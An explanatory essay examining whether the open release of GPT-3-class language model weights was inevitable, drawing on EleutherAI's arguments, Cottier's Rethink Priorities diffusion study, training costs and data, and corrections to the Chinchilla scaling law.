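# Does the open release of GPT-3-class language models follow inevitably from data and computing power?

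## What the claim says and what would make it true

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020 and kept on its own servers. Within about three years, people outside OpenAI could download models of similar ability. Many observers concluded that nobody could have prevented this, because the training text was on the internet, the computers were for sale, and the method was published. If they are right, a developer gains little by withholding a model, which matters for models much stronger than GPT-3. Whether they are right depends on what "inevitable" means.

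### Language models and GPT-3

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a family of models from Meta, defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, tokens or characters. A token is the unit of text the model handles, usually a word or part of one. Given a passage, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software generates text by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the passage, running the model again and repeating the process.

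The computation consists mostly of multiplying by a very large set of stored numbers, which researchers call parameters or weights. Before training, the weights are random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense network, one that uses all its weights on every token, a standard approximation is

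C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight per token, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports N as 175 billion and D as 300 billion, so the formula gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Such a training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which takes up about 350 gigabytes for GPT-3 at two bytes per weight. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further without asking its developer.

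GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense language model, but its design was close to that of its predecessor, GPT-2. The larger size meant that GPT-3 could often do a task after being given 10 to 100 worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4% this way, compared with a previous best of 68%.

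The gains were also predictable. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. In the simplest case, given in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), doubling the number of parameters multiplies the error by 2^(−α) for some positive exponent α, so a developer can estimate the improvement before paying for the run. Brown and colleagues extended the known trend by two orders of magnitude of compute and saw at most a slight departure from it. Readers of the paper therefore learned that a large model worked and roughly how much improvement more money would buy.

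OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it opened an API, a service through which approved customers send text to the model on OpenAI's machines and get text back. OpenAI (2020), in *OpenAI API*, gave control over misuse as one of its reasons, since a developer cannot adjust access to an open-source model that turns out to have harmful uses. That September the company made one exception to API-only access by licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020, *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft*).

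### The claim in its original form

The clearest early statement of the inevitability claim comes from EleutherAI, a group that was trying to make it true. EleutherAI says it began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), an EleutherAI essay, defended the plan against worries about misuse, and InfoQ (2021) attributed the defence to Leahy.

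The essay argues that more than 99% of the damage came with the GPT-3 paper's publication, because the paper revealed how simple such a model is to build: "The only secret was that it was possible." If the scaling laws hold, a well-funded actor needs only to spend more money, and OpenAI had estimated a lead of six months at best. If volunteers with donated computers can build one, just about anyone can. The essay also assumes that damage from such technologies is heavy-tailed, with the most dangerous 1% of actors causing more than 99% of it. Since nobody can keep the technology from those actors, it concludes that trying is "futile" and that the better course is to let everyone else study it.

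Leahy had already made the point more broadly to VentureBeat in early 2021. He said that the spread of GPT-3-type models was "part of an inevitable trend" of falling prices for convincing digital content, and that EleutherAI's decision to release or not would make no meaningful difference to that trend.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of the six models the essay lists as proof that well-funded actors were catching up, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, are older than GPT-3. Brown and colleagues cite them as predecessors, with 8 billion and 17 billion parameters respectively. The EleutherAI volunteers did not fully match GPT-3 either. In *Episode 3*, a 2022 Open Source Initiative podcast, Leahy said the models EleutherAI had released were much smaller and much less capable than GPT-3. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, Touvron and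 colleagues list EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, at 33.6% and GPT-3 at 43.9%.

The premise about harm is also disputable. It holds if the most dangerous actors are those, such as states, rich enough to buy a supercomputer and train a model themselves. It holds less well for spammers and harassers, who could run a downloaded model but could never train one. OpenAI had said it would cut off access for uses including spam and harassment. Leahy replied in the VentureBeat interview that anyone wanting to spread extremist material would find it cheaper to hire a troll farm. That may well have been true of GPT-3, but it depends on how weak the model was, so the argument becomes less convincing as models improve.

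EleutherAI's essay calls it unavoidable that rich actors will have GPT-3-class models, but it treats publishing the weights as a choice and spends most of its length arguing that the choice is a good one. EleutherAI did not claim that every model must end up public. The essay says the group would not release a quadrillion-parameter model if it had one, because no one could know what it might do. Leahy repeated this on the podcast and called the case for release "contingent". He also told VentureBeat that sufficiently large models would be out of reach for smaller actors. The general claim that open release follows from data and computing power is a later simplification.

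### Four links

Spelled out, the doctrine is a chain, and each of its four links can fail separately.

The training link is the claim that public text and purchasable computers are enough for an outsider to build a model as good as GPT-3. It would be refuted if outsiders who had both repeatedly failed, or if success turned out to depend on something scarcer, possibly skill. Leahy recalled on the podcast that around 2020 only a few dozen people in the world knew how to build such models, all of them inside large corporations, though he still ranked computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

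The uptake link is the claim that someone who can train such a model will do so. Capable organisations holding off for years would be evidence against it. The early record is mixed. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers before GPT-3 appeared, but seemed to lack the insight that such a model would be so useful. This favours EleutherAI's line about the only secret. It also means that data and computing power were not sufficient by themselves, since two of the world's best-equipped laboratories had both and had not built such a model.

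The next link is that someone who has trained the model publishes the weights online. This link would fail if every capable developer kept its weights private. It would be badly weakened if the developers who did publish had peculiar reasons that could easily have been absent, such as one company's commercial strategy or one government's grant. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models built in the two years before Meta's OPT-175B of May 2022, and none of their developers made the weights widely accessible.

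The last link, the no-brake link, holds that no company, funder, chip supplier or government could have interrupted any of this. One well-documented decision that prevented or long delayed a release would refute it. The EleutherAI essay itself contains a possible counterexample. If the GPT-3 paper did more than 99% of the damage, then OpenAI could have prevented that damage in the spring of 2020 by not publishing the paper.

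The chain is much more likely to hold because only one developer has to release the weights. If n developers can train the model and each independently has a probability p of releasing the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, three developers give a 27% chance of release and twenty give 88%. Cheaper training therefore raises the chance of release by letting more developers train the model, even if none becomes more willing to release it. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Developers who watch the same competitors and answer to the same regulators may all withhold their weights or all release them, in which case additional developers raise the chance much less.

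The claim looks stronger than it is because it is ambiguous about how long a release will take and who will have the model. "Eventually someone will release an equivalent" is almost impossible to refute, because no wait is long enough to disprove it, and it is of little practical use. "Within two or three years" is testable, and a delay of that length might matter to anyone preparing defences. By Cottier's dates, DeepMind privately had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months, but the first equivalent with weights available to outside researchers, OPT-175B, took 23 months, and researchers still had to apply for access. The seven-month figure is close to the six-month lead in the EleutherAI essay, but quoting it as the time to open release understates the delay by more than a factor of three.

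Weights comparable to GPT-3's had appeared by 2023, which shows that data and computing power can lead to open release. Showing that release was inevitable requires evidence about what would have happened if particular people had decided differently, and that evidence is hard to get because history ran only once.

### What counts as GPT-3-class

Any date given for the arrival of a GPT-3 equivalent depends on what counts as equivalent, and two definitions are in use. Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense network that predicts text token by token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He chose compute as the measure because anyone can estimate it from the parameter and token counts, while developers report different benchmarks, and scores are hard to compare between models trained mainly on Chinese text and those trained mainly on English. He acknowledged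 that compute is a flawed proxy because developers can waste it.

Under the other definition, a model belongs to the class if it performs about as well as GPT-3 on the same tests. In 2020 the two definitions covered mostly the same models. By February 2023 they no longer did, as Touvron and colleagues' figures for the LLaMA models show. The compute column uses the formula above.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
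|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 57.8% |

LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on MMLU and on five of the seven common-sense tests for which the paper gives both scores. It is GPT-3-class by performance but not by compute, which falls below Cottier's threshold.

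The reason, as the fourth column suggests, is that GPT-3's developers trained a huge network on comparatively little text. Later work showed that a smaller network trained on far more text makes better use of the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute to the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, and most of the rest to this rebalancing of size and data. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so rebalancing was the main large gain still to come. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. LLaMA-13B used a quarter of GPT-3's compute after 33 months, which is a little slower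 than even the slow end of that range. But Meta's team used more training compute than it needed to, training small models for longer so that they would take less compute to run.

The compute definition is also too broad, because it includes models far smaller than GPT-3. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same figure of 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as typical of models with one billion parameters trained on large datasets. By the formula, a model that small reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The Stack reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold.

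Whether a model performs as well as GPT-3 depends on the test. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which newer small models fit into fewer parameters, from obscure facts, which a model must store. Earlier research that Li draws on estimates that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li tested open-weight models released over several years on about 1,300 factual questions, graded by obscurity, and found that accuracy rose with model size but showed no detectable improvement over time at a given size. At 2 bits per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model can store 26 billion bits of fact, and GPT-3 could store 350 billion. GPT-3 probably did not use all of that capacity, given how little text it was trained on, and LLaMA-13B does slightly better than GPT-3 even on Natural Questions, which tests fairly ordinary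 facts. Still, a small model that matches GPT-3 on a test does not necessarily contain all the facts GPT-3 did.

Whether "GPT-3-class" is defined by performance or by training compute matters a good deal for the inevitability claim. Matching GPT-3's performance costs less every year, so the training link in the argument grows stronger over time whatever anyone decides. If the class is defined by compute, the threshold stays fixed, and only cheaper hardware or bigger budgets make it easier to reach.

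### The evidence base and its limits

Much of the quantitative evidence on the spread of GPT-3-class models comes from Cottier's study, so its limits affect the whole debate. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the study, which took about 500 hours, with most of the research done between April and August 2022. Cottier built a database and examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition. The other two, the Chinese model PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker, and he included them as attempts that fell short. The EleutherAI essay lists PanGu-α among the actors who were acquiring the capability.

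He consulted about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had experience building large language models and the rest were AI governance researchers. But he mostly could not get relevant information from the people who had made the nine models, so many of the figures are his own estimates, with 90% confidence intervals that are often very wide. For example, he estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with an interval from $5 million to $33 million. He says many of his main conclusions are a mix of argument and intuition without much hard evidence, and he trusts his account of what happened much more than his forecasts.

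The selection of cases may also be biased. Cottier gave priority to models that resembled GPT-3, that were meant to copy it, or that it had visibly influenced. This tends to make GPT-3's publication look decisive, because projects that would have gone ahead without it were less likely to be included. The sample also covers only models whose existence was public, so it would miss a company that matched GPT-3 secretly or someone who stole the model. Those gaps probably make private replication look slower and rarer than it was. They affect the dates of open releases much less, because open releases are public by definition.

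## What it takes to train a GPT-3-class model

An outsider building a GPT-3 equivalent in 2020 needed text, chips, and people who could keep an enormous program running for weeks. The inevitability claim is based only on the text and the chips. Whether this matters depends on how scarce each input was and how far money could make up for missing skill.

### Data

Developers of large language models took most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. The archive stores pages much as a browser receives them, including menus and adverts, so developers have to turn them into useful training text. EleutherAI did this openly within about half a year of its founding. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting English dataset in *The Pile*. It contains 825 gibibytes from 22 sources, and they published the code for building it.

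Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but the team got cleaner text by running an extraction program called jusText on the raw HTML. For a second web collection, they used the net upvotes on links posted to Reddit to estimate the quality of the linked pages without reading them. They then weighted the sources, so that one pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times, medical papers from PubMed Central twice and ordinary web pages once.

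To test whether the Pile was worth building, the team trained models the size of GPT-2 on it and on two versions of Common Crawl. The Pile models did much better on every component of the Pile, as expected, since they had trained on similar text. They also did better on tests from outside the Pile.

About 12% of the weighted dataset is Books3, a copy of the books on Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Calling open models' training data "public text" therefore slightly overstates how public it was.

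A volunteer group with no budget gathered about as much text for the Pile as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At the 0.29 tokens per byte that Gao and colleagues measured, the Pile comes to about 260 billion tokens, or nearly 400 billion counting the repeated sources. GPT-3's training run used 300 billion.

Removing duplicates is harder than it sounds. The Pile's average document is about 6 kibibytes long, so there are roughly 150 million documents and 10^16 possible pairs, far too many to compare one by one. The usual remedy is to break each document into short overlapping pieces and compute a compact signature from them, in such a way that documents with many pieces in common tend to get matching signatures. The program then compares only documents whose signatures match. It measures their overlap by the Jaccard similarity,

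J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of pieces the two documents share divided by the number of distinct pieces in both together. EleutherAI's pass over its Common Crawl text took several days on a machine with a very large memory.

It evidently missed many duplicates. Meta's researchers used part of the Pile when they tried to copy GPT-3, and Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that it was "particularly full of duplicate documents". They discarded documents whose similarity to another was 0.95 or more. They also left out several of the Pile's sources, some because they had made small test models unstable. With the Reddit conversations and news stories they added, the collection came to 180 billion tokens, so a training run of 300 billion tokens went through it more than one and a half times.

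The data cost little by the standards of the field. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that producing GPT-3's raw dataset cost about $660,000, with a 90% interval from $270,000 to $1.3 million, and that the average project spent 31 times as much on computing. He also estimates that the lack of a ready-made dataset, and of code to process one, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks, with an interval from one week to ten. The dollar figure covers gathering the text but not paying the people who wrote it. If developers had to pay them, data could easily become the most expensive input.

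### Computing power

By the formula C ≈ 6ND, GPT-3's training run took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's copy, OPT-175B, had the same number of parameters and a training schedule of the same length, so the figure applies to it as well. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 992 of NVIDIA's A100 chips and got up to 147 teraFLOP/s out of each, which is 147 trillion operations per second. Together the chips could do

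992 × 1.47 × 10^14 ≈ 1.46 × 10^17 FLOP per second

and at that rate the whole run takes 2.16 million seconds, or 25 days. It actually took about two months.

The 25-day figure already allows for some waste. Meta's best speed was 47% of the 312 teraFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists as the A100's theoretical maximum. Chips in a large cluster sit idle much of the time until results arrive from other chips.

Much of the remaining gap comes from breakdowns. Over the two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and the team estimates that it restarted automatically at least 70 more times, which makes about one restart every 14 hours. At each manual stop, engineers ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, took them out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Any computation since that checkpoint was lost. The team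 cycled out more than 100 machines. At the usual eight chips per machine, the cluster had 124, though some machines may have failed more than once.

The other problem was mathematical. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, drifts downward in a healthy run, but in Meta's run it sometimes shot up and did not recover. Engineers call this divergence. When it happened, the team would go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. Choosing the checkpoint took judgement. The team had noticed that divergences tended to coincide with a spike in the outputs of the network's last layer and the collapse of a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero. They therefore looked for restart points where the factor had not collapsed and after which the outputs would settle down. They also tried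 a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

Cottier estimates that training itself took 33 days of a 78-day project. If that is right, stoppages and repeated work took up nearly half of the two months. Averaged over the full two months, each chip did useful work at about a fifth of its rated speed. Dividing the number of operations by the chips' rated speed would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of training a GPT-3-class model.

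### Skill and published know-how

The engineering is difficult mainly because the model does not fit on one chip. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. The standard training algorithm, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight, which Meta stored at four bytes each. Together, the weights and averages take up 1.75 terabytes, enough to fill 22 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any computation begins.

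A developer therefore has to split the work among many chips. Tensor parallelism divides each large multiplication among several chips. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass their results along. In data parallelism, groups of chips process different stretches of text and then combine their updates to the model. Large training runs use these methods together, and a poor combination leaves most of the chips idle.

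In 2020 OpenAI did not release the software it had used to split GPT-3 across many chips. NVIDIA's code library Megatron-LM, public since September 2019, can split models of this kind, and a paper by NVIDIA's researchers in April 2021 explained how to combine the splitting methods on thousands of chips. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it gains when more people can train large models. Microsoft published a similar library called DeepSpeed. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BigScience collaboration behind the model BLOOM used both libraries, and Meta used Megatron-LM. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that both were frustrating to work with but that Megatron-LM was "really fast".

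OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Finding good ones normally takes many trial runs. Zhang and colleagues at Meta largely reused OpenAI's, partly to lower the risk of instability. EleutherAI based its hyperparameters on OpenAI's because it could not afford a search at that scale. Cottier estimates that the disclosure saved a developer copying GPT-3 about 8% of total computing costs (interval 1% to 20%), or around $440,000 for a project like Meta's.

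He puts a higher value on code, at least for amateurs. He thinks that if OpenAI had published its training software, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived about two months sooner and OPT-175B about two weeks sooner. The gain is smaller for OPT-175B because Meta had professional engineers who could write most of what they needed, while GPT-NeoX-20B was built by EleutherAI's part-time volunteers.

The core teams were small. Rethink Priorities counts 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B. Cottier judges that a team needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, and that about 40% of its members need to work on the infrastructure for distributed training. Universities had trouble hiring such people. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that writing distributed training code takes different skills from a doctoral student's usual work and earns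 the student little credit.

It is hard to say how scarce the skill was, because the best test case, the GPT-NeoX-20B team, never got enough chips to attempt a full GPT-3. Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, and their code ran at about 38% of the chips' rated speed, not far below Meta's best. Black thought there was a 40 to 50% chance that his team had the skill to build a full GPT-3. Cottier thought that overconfident, since a model nine times larger would have brought problems they had not met, but he still put the chance above 20%. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, said that they had already trained several smaller models, had talked at length to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and "probably got a bit lucky". Leahy's recollection that only a few dozen people knew how to do this may have been true in 2020, but it was probably out of date by early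 2022, because the code had spread and researchers had shared what they knew in conversation.

### How skill and money trade off

Cottier ties chips and skill together in one equation. In slightly simplified notation, the computing budget B for a project is

B = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final training run, and P is the list price of one operation on a rented chip running at full speed. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, which Cottier sets at 0.3 for developers who own their chips. U is utilisation, the share of the chip's rated speed that the team achieves. K is total computing divided by the computing in the final run, so it covers experiments and failed attempts.

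In 2022 Google Cloud rented out an A100 for $2.93 an hour. At 312 teraFLOP/s, that makes P about $2.6 × 10^−18 per operation, so the arithmetic for training GPT-3 would cost about $820,000 with no failures or idle chips. Any further cost depends on who trains the model. Cottier works through three budgets. The last row of the table applies his equation to the values he assumes.

| | Leading laboratory | Startup with experienced engineers | Four people with little experience |
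|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Utilisation (U) | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Total over final run (K) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of list price (D) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Resulting cost | $0.98 million | $2.9 million | $8.6 million |

The inexperienced team pays almost nine times as much as the laboratory for the same model. Renting chips instead of owning them accounts for about a factor of two. The other factor of four comes from inexperience, which leaves chips idle and causes runs to fail.

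The $1 million case is close to the lowest cost anyone could achieve. It assumes 50% utilisation, which Google's PaLM was the only model Cottier knew of to have reached, and a K of 2, which requires knowing almost exactly how to succeed at the first attempt. In his summary, he gives a higher estimate of $2 million for the leading laboratories, with an interval from $0.5 million to $5 million, and counts between three and seven organisations that could have trained a GPT-3-class model for that amount. The $10 million case has an interval from $3 million to $30 million. He is 70% confident that the implications of his cost model are roughly right, but warns that utilisation does not actually rise linearly with experience. EleutherAI also fits the cost model poorly. Its K was only 1.5, so it wasted less than the model assumes even for a leading laboratory, although Biderman considered that exceptional.

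Cottier uses these estimates to rank what held other developers back. Access to computing power comes first and expertise second, with data and algorithmic ideas well behind. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries for the average project, with an interval of 3 to 81. Cottier also puts computing at 87% of the two combined, which implies a ratio of less than seven. The figures probably differ because a few extreme cases pull up the average ratio, but both show computing costing far more than salaries.

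The case for ranking computing power first rests on more than prices. EleutherAI had text and some skill, but it stopped at 20 billion parameters because its sponsor, the cloud company CoreWeave, could not supply more chips. PanGu-α had over 200 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, and Cottier does not know whether its developers were limited by money, time or the ability to fix a technical fault.

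The salary comparison, though, is a poor measure of how much skill matters, as Cottier himself points out. A laboratory may be unable to hire the right engineers at any ordinary salary. His equation also counts a team's lack of skill as extra spending on chips. In the $10 million case, around three quarters of the computing cost is due to the team's inefficient use of the hardware. Expertise therefore probably matters more than its second place in the ranking suggests. The ranking does show that only a rich organisation could make up for a lack of expertise by spending more.

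### How much cheaper the second one was

Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million for OPT-175B and $12 million for GPT-3. Including experiments and failures, it estimates totals of $6 million for OPT-175B and $49 million for GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
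| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell about sevenfold, but taking opposite ends of the two intervals gives a factor anywhere from about 2 to 22. The cost clearly fell, mostly because of new hardware. OpenAI had used NVIDIA's V100, which has a rated speed of 125 teraFLOP/s and 32 gigabytes of memory. The A100 has two and a half times as much of each, and in 2022 Google Cloud charged about the same for either. Meta got this discount simply because it started later.

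OPT-175B was also a reasonably good copy of GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that, without worked examples in the input, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks, fell short on three, and gave erratic results on several others. It compared somewhat less well with GPT-3 when the input included examples, and the ability to learn from such examples was what had made GPT-3 notable.

### The saving from a better recipe

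Meta copied GPT-3's proportions just as a cheaper way to train such models was becoming public. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann reported training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate, and demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

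One of their three methods was to fit a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the error added by having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error added by training on too little text. Cottier used the published values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) to work out what an efficient GPT-3 would need.

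GPT-3's own N and D give a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002. Four fifths of the avoidable error comes from the shortage of text. The task is then to find the N and D that reach the same loss with the smallest product, since computing cost is proportional to N × D. At the cheapest point a 1% increase in N reduces the loss exactly as much as a 1% increase in D, which means that

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

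Solving this together with the target loss gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, or 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. Cottier used this figure to estimate that the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent would cost $290,000 on a developer's own chips and $960,000 on rented ones.

But the published values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that they implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so the team extracted it from a chart in the paper, using the position of each dot to find a model's size and training compute, and the dot's colour to find its loss. They recovered 240 usable points and refitted the formula.

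Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two errors. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited training text by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The fitting program had also stopped too early. It was set to halt once further improvement became negligible, and Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all their models instead of adding them, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller than it was. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The same fault had produced confidence intervals so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated it would take some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

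The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Repeating Cottier's calculation with them changes the answer substantially.

| Values used | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.06 × 10^23 | 3.0 times |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 20 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.31 × 10^23 | 2.4 times |
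| Besiroglu's corrected fit | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.92 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |

The saving falls from threefold to about 1.6-fold, because the published values overstated how much a lack of text had limited GPT-3, and so how much a developer could gain by supplying more. Cottier's two cost estimates rise accordingly, to around $530,000 and $1.75 million. The efficient model also has 41 billion parameters, not the 15 billion he thought. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 82 gigabytes, slightly too much for a single 80-gigabyte chip, which would have held the smaller model easily.

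This affects Cottier's conclusion that by December 2022 a group like EleutherAI was capable of matching GPT-3. He based it on GPT-NeoX-20B, which had already used 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP. His post mistakenly describes that as "roughly 3x" GPT-3's compute, but by his own figures it is about a third. Under the published scaling law, that was nearly enough compute to match GPT-3, and EleutherAI would have needed only more text and a slightly smaller model. Under the corrected law, it would have needed twice as much compute as it had obtained.

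The corrected figure is still uncertain, because GPT-3 is about ten times larger than the largest model in Hoffmann's experiments and the formula has to be extrapolated. The formula also fits badly for models trained on very little text per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unexpectedly high. GPT-3 had more text per parameter than those models, but if it also did worse than the formula predicts, the true saving is larger than 1.6.

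Later research has mostly supported the general advice but has not settled the exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance on balancing parameters and tokens held up. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines the fitting procedure, which starts a search from each point on a grid and keeps the best result. The original grid has 4,500 starting points, and the paper calls its limits and spacing "entirely heuristic".

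The corrected formula gives Meta's LLaMA-13B a loss of 2.05, slightly worse than GPT-3's 2.01, and Hoffmann's published values also put it slightly behind. Yet LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most shared tests with a quarter of the compute. The comparison is imperfect, because loss does not track test scores exactly and Meta used different text. But it suggests that rebalancing model size and data explains only part of the fall in the compute needed, and that better text and many small design changes explain the rest.

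### Prices in 2026

By 2026 the standard rented chip was NVIDIA's H100. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now publishes teaching code for language models, gives a price of about $24 an hour for a machine with eight of them, or $3 per chip. If an H100 worked no faster than Meta's A100s did, GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations would take 595,000 chip-hours and cost $1.8 million. In fact it is much faster. NVIDIA rates it at about 990 teraFLOP/s, and at 40% utilisation the sum becomes

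3.15 × 10^23 / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 8.0 × 10^8 chip-seconds ≈ 221,000 chip-hours

which costs about $660,000. A thousand chips would finish in nine days if none of them failed. The same calculation at Google Cloud's 2022 price for the A100 gives about $2 million, so renting the arithmetic has become three times cheaper in four years.

That is the price of repeating GPT-3 with its original, wasteful proportions. A run the size of LLaMA-13B's would cost about $160,000. The inexperienced team in Cottier's equation, which gets 30% utilisation and uses five times the computing of the final run, would spend around $4.4 million on a GPT-3-sized model and $1.1 million on a LLaMA-sized one. These figures are probably somewhat low, because a thousand chips with fast connections between them cost more to rent than 125 separate machines. They change where data falls in the ranking, because the final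 run for a GPT-3-sized model now costs about as much as Cottier's estimate for gathering GPT-3's raw text. However, a new developer can download a good dataset for free.

*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports training a model that outscores the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565. The training took about three hours on one eight-chip machine and cost $73. The report puts the cost of training the original in 2019 at $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

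The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 60% a year. Karpathy credits faster chips, faster software, a newer training algorithm called Muon and a better-filtered set of web pages. The code is about a thousand lines long, and he took most of the improvements from another public project, where contributors compete to train a small model quickly.

The same 600-fold fall can't be assumed to hold for GPT-3. The $73 covers only the final run, not the long series of experiments before it, many of which failed. Karpathy also found that settings tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones. More importantly, eight H100s running for three hours could perform at most 9 × 10^19 operations, even at full rated speed, which is about 1/3,600 of GPT-3's total. A three-hour run on one machine avoids nearly everything that made OPT-175B difficult. The result does show how fast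 the skill needed to reach a fixed level of performance can turn into code that anyone can copy.

### Whether data and computing power are enough

When people first made the claim, training a GPT-3-class model took more than data and computing power. Meta had plenty of both, along with professional engineers, but its run still relied on OpenAI's hyperparameters, NVIDIA's code and EleutherAI's text. Each was public because someone had decided to publish it. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which the release of tools, datasets and methods speeds the spread of a model whose weights remain private. He rates open-source training software as the most important driver, followed by the details that accumulate in research papers, and then datasets and smaller models.

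By his estimates, though, lacking the missing pieces would have delayed a copier by weeks or months. Without OpenAI's hyperparameters, a copier would have spent perhaps 8% more on computing. Without the Pile, Meta would have had to collect more text itself. Losing Megatron-LM would have been a bigger setback, but a large company could have written a substitute, as Google and OpenAI had already done. The short list was roughly right for an organisation with $10 million to spend and a reason to spend it, because such an organisation could buy the chips, hire the engineers and pay for their mistakes.

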